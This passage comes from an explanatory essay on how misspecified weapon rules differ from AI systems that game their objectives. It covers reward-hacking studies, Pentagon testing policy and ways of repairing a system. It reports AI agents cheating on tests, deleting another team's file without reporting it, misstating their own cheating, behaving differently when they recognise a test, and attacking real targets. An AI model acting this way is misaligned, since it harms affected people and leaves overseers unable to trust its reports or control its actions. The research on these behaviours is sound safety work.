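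Every frontier model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. After reinforcement learning, the rate of gaming rose by an average of 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. The models had trained largely on mathematics and coding problems, so they may have learned these exploits directly, but the researchers could not inspect the frontier models' training to check.

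Telling a model not to use a particular exploit lowered the gaming rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The instruction nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but had much less effect in the coding traps. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to work less well in practice, because users would rarely know in advance which exploits to forbid. They acknowledge that some of their tasks may be ambiguous about what counts as correct behaviour.

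In December 2026 the safety-testing startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that covers newer models. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table shows some of these results. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

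| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Very different patterns can produce the same average. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, about the same as one that cheated occasionally in all 25. The first pattern would be much easier to find and guard against.

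Gray Swan's test also covers more than scoring loopholes. In one example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent freed up space but harmed another team, much as a minefield can stop a tank column and also kill a farmer. A short script that deleted the largest file would have done the same damage without any search, and an investigator who saw only the deletion could not tell whether the agent or a script was responsible.

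The low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table do not show that gaming has declined since the May study, because the scenarios and definitions differ. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. A model trained on them might do well only because it had learned the test.

To count cheating, AISI used a language model to read each run's full sequence of reasoning and actions and flag any step outside the task's scope or against its rules. The monitor may miss cases, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm the cases that its own transcript-reading tool found, but warned that the tool could have missed others.

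Models are unreliable when asked about their own cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked five frontier models about it afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning during the task can reveal more. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. A fixed rule produces no reasoning to read, but its code contains everything that such reasoning could reveal.

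### When the system can recognise a test

All these tests assume that a system behaves the same way in a trial as in use. Some models now state in their reasoning that they are being tested, as AISI (2026) found when it replayed the scenario from the Mythos 5 incident. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often stated that they were in a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the lower attack rate, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

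A model can also be wrong about whether its situation is simulated. In the original test, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network, but it had real internet access. It took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

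Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw very few explicit remarks by models about being tested. They point out that this count is only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, since a model may recognise one without mentioning it and most companies release little of their models' reasoning. If a system behaves differently when it recognises a trial, then, as with testing a weapon only in good weather, 3,000 trials without a failure put a limit on its failure rate only in recognisable trials.

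A fixed rule can behave differently in a test only if it has an input that differs between tests and real use. A pressure plate gives the same result on a test range as on a road if the load is the same. Ordinary code can recognise a test if somebody writes it to. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and cleaned the exhaust properly only during those tests. A weapon can also do better in trials without recognising anything, for instance if the target drones fly straight and every friendly transponder works. Testers can correct that by making the trials more realistic. For a system that looks for signs of a test, more realism helps only if it removes those signs.

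The percentages do not carry over to weapons. Language models receive tasks in words and can open files, edit code or look for the program that grades them. An air-defence computer can take far fewer actions, and most of these experiments concern office work, programming or computer security. The rates also vary too much between scenarios to predict the rate for a new task. The experiments do show that a trained system can pick up gaming as a general habit and that tests can miss it. This applies to weapons with learned components or a run-time search. It would also apply if developers had a language model write a fixed targeting rule and revise it until it passed a set of tests, since the coding traps caught models gaming in very similar conditions.

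### What the Pentagon counts as a failure

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the main American policy on developing and testing autonomous weapons. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves, whether or not they use AI, but excludes mines. Automatic defences that protect crewed ships or bases under an operator's supervision do not need the senior review required for other autonomous weapons, but they must still meet the directive's testing requirements.

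The department defines a failure as a loss of intended functionality or an inability "to perform as intended or designed". A misspecified rule performs as designed but not as intended, so it can count as a failure even though nothing has broken. The same is true of a system that games its score. The directive then lists possible causes, which fit some kinds of failure better than others:

| Kind of failure | Nearest wording in the directive |
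| --- | --- |
| Hardware fault | "malfunctions" |
| Implementation bug | "software coding errors" |
| Brittleness | "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" |
| Enemy games the rule | "jamming, spoofing, decoys" |
| Misspecification | No named cause |
| System games its own score | No named cause |

The department writes that the list is not exhaustive, so it does not exclude the last two rows. An article from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) shows that the 2012 version also ended its list with jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations. Specification gaming was little known outside AI research in 2012 but well known by 2023.

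The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". A weapon that never fired would avoid all unintended engagements, but it would not satisfy this definition because it would fail to meet its mission objectives.

The directive requires rigorous verification and validation, followed by realistic trials. Weapons must work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testers have to consider an enemy who searches for gaps. Any change to the system after the initial operational tests requires further testing to confirm it has not weakened critical safety features. The armed services must also monitor for changes in the weapon's surroundings that require new tests. Had this monitoring requirement applied to Patriot in 2003, it would have been a reason to retest the system's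 criteria with many friendly aircraft in the sky.

The directive comes closest to addressing gaming when it requires an "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", but it does not define the phrase. Testers could meet the requirement by varying the score and strengthening the search, but they could also meet it by running ordinary trials and reporting that nothing unexpected happened. A faster computer that widened a weapon's run-time search would lead to new tests only if somebody recognised it as a relevant change to the system.

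On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it compressed testing. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon's directives website still has the January 2023 version.

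Existing rules on monitoring have not always reached the people who build the systems. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the ten projects were still at an early stage.

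The Pentagon has made repeat safety reviews of counter-drone weapons rarer. Under a memorandum reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, the services will not review the same system, configuration and use case again "unless a material change creates a new risk". This saves work when nothing relevant has changed, but Patriot's criteria became dangerous in 2003 because the air traffic around the battery had changed. A change like that would lead to a new review only if the officials in charge counted the surroundings as part of the use case.

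## Correcting a rule and correcting an optimizer

Engineers can correct a mine that explodes under tractors by changing its trigger. Correcting a program that fires at drones while a missile gets through is different, because if engineers forbid that choice, the program searches for the best one still allowed.

### Four corrections for a fixed rule

The most direct correction is to narrow the target profile. Article 36 cites research from Loughborough University showing that a skipping child can press down with more than 150 kg, enough to set off many anti-vehicle mines. Raising the threshold to 300 kg would probably protect both the child and a small car, but a heavy tractor would still set off the mine, and some light military vehicles would pass safely.

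Designers can also add an independent condition. Suppose a radar check mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, and a heat check mistakes one in 20. If their errors are independent, a battery that requires both checks will mistake one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile. But it will also miss more real missiles. If each check recognises 95 percent of them, both will recognise only about 90 percent. Errors are also often not independent. For example, two friendly codes sent by the same transponder can both stop when its power supply fails.

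An added condition can also be an exception, such as holding fire when an ambulance is near. The exception needs its own sensor profile, which can miss an ambulance with muddy markings or spare an enemy truck with a red cross painted on it. Article 36 also objects that the law presumes people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, while a weapon with such exceptions spares only those that give the right signal. Commanders might also trust the exception and use the weapon in places they would otherwise have avoided. Article 36 therefore suggests that operators should not count on such exceptions when they estimate the harm to civilians.

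Restricting where and when the weapon operates leaves the profile unchanged but exposes fewer wrong objects to it. If safe corridors kept nine in ten of the 41,000 friendly flights away from the batteries, expected losses at an error rate of one in 20,000 would fall from about two aircraft to about 0.2. These limits have to be maintained. Fences around minefields decay and the soldiers guarding the minefields sometimes have to flee, but the mines remain active.

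Human confirmation helps if the operator has information that the computer lacks. A crew that sees little beyond the computer's label will usually confirm it, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did. People also misidentify targets without a computer's label. The Defense Science Board counted three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in 2003, and in one of them an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system.

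Once engineers correct a fixed rule, nothing in the weapon works against the correction. A mine's new threshold lasts until the mechanism wears out or somebody changes it.

The correction can still create an error elsewhere in the rule set. Suppose a battery applies two rules in order. The first labels any silent, diving object an anti-radiation missile, and the second labels any other fast object heading for the battery a ballistic missile. If programmers narrow the first rule so that a friendly jet no longer matches it, the jet matches the second rule and the battery fires on it anyway. Procedures can interact in the same way. By one account, the standby precaution that followed the Tornado's loss contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown.

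Engineers can look for such side effects by running the same recorded flights through the old and new rule sets and inspecting every case where the results differ. The Pentagon has a duty to retest a weapon after a change, and this is a good reason for it. The comparison will miss any differences that the recordings don't cover, but the rule set will not produce new ones by itself.

### What a narrower profile costs

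Suppose a broad profile catches all nine missiles fired in a war and misclassifies one friendly flight in 20,000 as a missile. A narrow profile catches eight of the nine and misclassifies one friendly flight in 200,000. There are 41,000 friendly flights, and the batteries shoot down every aircraft they misclassify.

| Profile | Missiles missed | Friendly aircraft lost (expected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
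| Broad | 0 | 41,000 / 20,000 = 2.05 |
| Narrow | 1 | 41,000 / 200,000 = 0.205 |

The narrow profile saves 1.845 aircraft on average and lets one missile through. Let *a* be the cost of losing an aircraft and *m* the cost of missing a missile. The broad profile costs 2.05*a* and the narrow one costs *m* + 0.205*a*, so the narrow profile is better if

*m* < 1.845*a*.

If a missed missile does as much harm as losing one aircraft, the harm from the narrow profile equals the loss of 1.205 aircraft and the harm from the broad one equals the loss of 2.05. If a missed missile does as much harm as losing five aircraft, the figure for the narrow profile rises to 5.205 and the broad profile is much better.

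If we count only deaths and each aircraft carries two people, as the Tornado did, the two profiles are equally good when a missed missile kills 3.69 people on average. The Scud that hit the barracks at Dhahran killed 28, but one that lands in empty desert kills nobody. The 2003 war doesn't help much in estimating the average. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units definitely stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably stopped the ninth, and none of the missiles did any damage.

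A heavier attack again favours the broad profile. With 90 missiles, the narrow one would be better only if each miss did less harm than the loss of 0.18 aircraft. Article 36 accepts that commanders may switch between approved profiles between uses, provided they understand each one, but suggests prohibiting profiles that change while the weapon is operating.

In practice, a commander would choose between estimates. Testers would need about 600,000 flights without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that the narrow profile's error rate is no higher than one in 200,000. But the rates at least don't depend on how the weapon responds to the correction, as they do for a weapon that searches.

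### Closing one loophole at a time

The weapon-to-target assignment program fires its two interceptors at two drones instead of the missile, although the missile would do ten times as much damage as a drone. Engineers who treated this as a faulty rule might ban that allocation. The program would then pick the highest-scoring allocation that remained.

| Bans so far | Program's choice | Expected damage prevented |
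| --- | --- | --- |
| None | One interceptor for each drone | 1.8 |
| No firing at two different drones | One for the missile, one for a drone | 3.9 |
| Also no single interceptor for the missile | Both for the same drone | 0.99 |
| Also no doubling up on a drone | Both for the missile | 5.1 |

The engineers intend the second ban to make the program send both interceptors at the missile, but it produces a worse result than having no bans, and they need a third ban to get what they wanted. If they had changed the score so that the missile counted as ten drones, the program would have made the best choice immediately. Bans work only if the engineers can list every bad option that scores higher than the best good one, which is impractical when there are billions of allocations.

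A single computing task for AI agents can contain several loopholes. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told AI models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 tasks, and the models could pass 323 without doing the work. One task was to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Agents used three different tricks, and a check that catches one misses the other two. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, some started a dummy process that looked like the display program, and some replaced the command that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the expected answer.

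Zhong and colleagues automated the repairs. One model attacks a task's scoring program, a second patches the hole, and a third confirms that an honest solution still passes. The first model then attacks again. On KernelBench, where the task is to write faster code for graphics processors, this cut the success rate of previously reported exploits from 62 percent to zero. On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of tasks, the rate fell only from 50 to 39 percent. The KernelBench tasks they hardened all share one scoring program, which probably made them easier to secure.

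The third model matters because a patch can be too strict. To save money on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues tested the patches against a stock solution instead, and the patches blocked a legitimate way of loading code that the stock solution did not use. Patching an optimizer's score can therefore cause the same kind of error as narrowing a target profile too far.

A system can also obey the wording of a ban and keep using the exploit the ban was meant to stop. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated systems of rules, such as airline ticket contracts and drug patent law, and trained language models to score well under them. Whenever a model found a loophole, the setup added a written ban to the model's instructions, and any plan that broke a ban scored zero. For 32 of the simulations, the researchers took real regulations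 and removed amendments that had closed loopholes. The main model rediscovered 61 percent of those loopholes without being asked to look for them.

Liu and colleagues ran five simulations for 100 rounds. The model reached its highest scores early but kept finding loopholes. Many of the bans covered only the visible form of an exploit, so later plans often used the same mechanism, reworded to comply.

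Making the penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but hardly changed the share of loopholes that the model eventually found. The most effective change to training, which made the model's plans less varied, reduced that share from 70 to 57 percent in three simulations. Liu and colleagues caution that these results show only that standard training defences were insufficient in their set-up. A language model simulated the consequences of each plan, so the experiment is evidence about how searches respond to bans, not about how much harm would result in a real society.

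### Repairing the reward with feedback

The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, changes what the search is rewarded for. It keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction to add to it:

repaired reward = original reward + correction.

In each round, the researchers train an agent on the current reward. They pair recordings of this agent with recordings of a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human drivers, and a judge picks the better recording in each pair. They then use these judgments to fit the correction, and train a new agent.

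If the original reward ranks a pair of recordings correctly, the method discourages any change. If the ranking is wrong, the method tries to lower the reward for the worse recording rather than raise it for the better one, because most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high. Raising the reward for the reference policy's actions could also lead the agent to copy them and stop exploring.

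The numbers in this example are invented, but the paper analyses cases with the same structure:

| Option | Original reward | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C (reference policy) | 5 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 12 |

The agent starts by choosing A, the worst option. The judge prefers C, so the method lowers A's reward to below 5. After this one comparison, the agent moves to B, a good option that the judge had never seen. The judge prefers B to C, but the reward already predicts this, so the reward stays the same and the agent never tries D.

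Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on versions of four simulations that Laidlaw and colleagues had also used: traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and the tomato-watering robot. They compared it with learning a reward from scratch, other ways of repairing the reward, and keeping the agent close to the reference policy. After two rounds, it performed far better than every alternative in three simulations and as well as the best alternative in traffic. Within the number of comparisons tested, it eventually matched or beat every alternative, and it did better than the reference policy in all four simulations.

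The tomato simulation shows how feedback can create a new loophole. The original reward was faulty because the robot could visit a sprinkler that made dry tomatoes look watered. A rival method did not use that reward and instead learned a new one from 1,800 comparisons between runs. Runs that visited more tomatoes always won these comparisons, so the learned reward gave points for being on any tomato square. The robot went to one tomato and stayed there.

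A program, not a person, judged the recordings, generating preferences from the true reward with some random error. Each round took 361 comparisons for the tomatoes and the traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. If an officer took a minute to compare two recorded engagements, a round of 6,241 would take 104 hours. The paper's proof that the method resolves reward hacking covers only hacking relative to the reference policy, and assumes error-free judgments.

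In the insulin simulation, training an agent for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made its results worse. This suggests that the repaired reward still had flaws that the agent could exploit only after a longer search. A repaired reward may work for a short search and fail for a longer one, whereas a mine's new threshold works equally well however long the mine is in the ground.

### Penalising the known loopholes

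*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested a different approach on a simulated cleaning robot. Osei kept the faulty score and penalised the ways of exploiting it. The robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or hide the dirt under a rug. The faulty score comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, up to a maximum of 24. The true reward counts the units delivered to the bin.

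Osei trained one agent on the sensor's count for 500 episodes of 40 steps. A second agent also lost two points each time it covered dirt, and two more if it ended an episode still carrying some. Covering a square raised the count by one, so with the penalty the agent lost one point overall. This agent trained for 800 episodes, and half of each training batch came from 20 recorded runs by an honest robot.

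| | Sensor count only | With penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Squares covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered | 0 | 2 |

The sensor gave both agents the same score. Osei proved that in this grid

gain in sensor count = units delivered + penalised events.

A delivered unit adds one to the count and one to the deliveries. A unit that the robot hides, or is still carrying at the end, adds one to the count and one to the penalised events. The number of penalised events therefore equals the gap between the proxy and the true reward. If designers stopped the robot after *K* penalised events, its deliveries could fall at most *K* short of its gain in the count. This guarantee doesn't ensure any cleaning, since a robot that does nothing also satisfies it. Osei did not train an agent under such a limit.

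The second agent's figures are 3 = 2 + 1. It had covered nothing, so the one penalised event means it was still carrying a unit at the end, although Osei writes that it abandoned none. The first agent's figures are inconsistent. A count of 23 means three squares had stopped looking dirty, but Osei's check of the formula lists a gain of two.

The results come from a single layout and one final run for each agent. They also can't separate the effect of the penalties from the effects of the honest demonstrations and the longer training. The demonstrations clearly mattered. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote them in the agent's memory, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards those of the first agent.

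Osei could penalise every loophole because the grid had only two. If the robot could also turn the sensor away from the dirt, it could raise the count without making a delivery or incurring a penalty, and the formula would fail. Designers of a real weapon that searches at run time would rarely have a complete list of loopholes.

### What each remedy acts on

Reward repair and Osei's penalties both change the objective. Dharna and colleagues recommend revising the reward when it is flawed, and changing the environment when the reward is reasonable but a bug or missing constraint allows a shortcut. They add that the distinction is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

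Removing the shortcut can work very well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that restricting AI agents' access cut their exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while their success rate stayed at about 83 percent. The most effective single measure was protecting the evaluation from the agents, followed by limiting their access to files. In *Maco-RL* (2026), coding agents copied solutions from a project's version history, build files and duplicate folders, so the developers deleted these sources and protected the test files. Agents can't copy a deleted file, however strong their search, but they may find another one that the developers overlooked.

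| What the remedy changes | Example | Misspecified fixed rule | System that games its score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text of the rule | Raise a mine's threshold | Corrects the error | Closes one loophole |
| Objective | Count the missile as ten drones | No effect | Corrects the cause if the new score is right |
| Strength of the search | Try fewer options, or stay close to a reference policy | No effect | Makes loopholes less likely, but may also miss good solutions |
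| Permitted actions | Limit the area, or require consent to fire | Reduces the harm | Blocks every loophole that needs those actions |

### Costs of the wrong diagnosis

If engineers patch an optimizer as though it were a rule, the bad behaviour may disappear from the next test, and they may conclude that the first patch solved the problem. After such a patch, the assignment program would send one interceptor at the missile and one at a drone, which is better than before but still not the best choice. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, patching also made later exploits harder to recognise, because they complied with the wording of the bans.

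The opposite mistake is to treat a broad rule as if it had motives. If investigators had concluded that the Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down the Tornado because it was seeking kills, they might have added a penalty for hitting friendly aircraft, or run surprise tests to see whether it behaved differently when unobserved. But the battery had no score that a penalty could lower, and the next silent, diving jet would have met the same criteria. In the worked example, keeping the broad profile instead of the narrow one leads to the loss of about 1.8 more aircraft per 41,000 flights.

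Investigators might even replace the fixed rule with a trained system, hoping to give it better motives. This would introduce a search, and with it a risk of gaming that the old weapon did not have. Liu and colleagues open their paper with the philosopher Mengzi's line about a man who stabs someone and then says, "It was not I; it was the weapon." Talk of a weapon's motives likewise draws attention away from the people who chose its criteria.

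### If supervision helps in both cases

An army's first response need not depend on whether its weapon follows a bad rule or games its score, because human supervision and limits on use help in both cases. Before it knows why the weapon hit the wrong target, the army can suspend it, shrink its area of operation or require an operator's consent for each shot. Retesting and checking results against an independent record are also useful either way.

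These shared remedies reduce the harm but leave its cause in place. To match the narrow profile's 0.205 expected losses, crews using the broad profile would have to reject 90 percent of its false alarms. If they rejected half, the expected loss would still be about one aircraft. They would have to maintain the 90 percent rate for as long as the weapon was in service, often with less than a minute to decide.

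Supervision can also weaken when the system searches. If a weapon's score counts approved strikes, its search may come to favour targets that look convincing on the operator's display, whereas a fixed rule's false alarms do not adapt to the operator. Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring outcomes, because watching for bad intentions would not be enough. The language models they tested often refused direct requests for loopholes, but almost never refused requests to maximise a score.

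Fixed rules and optimizers mostly need different lasting repairs. Rewriting the target profile corrects a fixed rule, while changing the score or weakening the search helps only if there is a search. A weapon that engineers tuned until it passed its trials may need both kinds of repair. In the earlier example of a gun that had to detect 16 of 20 drones, the Army could restore the strict threshold, and its guns would immediately misidentify fewer friendly aircraft. But if the trials still included no friendly aircraft, the next team to tune the gun would have the same reason to loosen the threshold.
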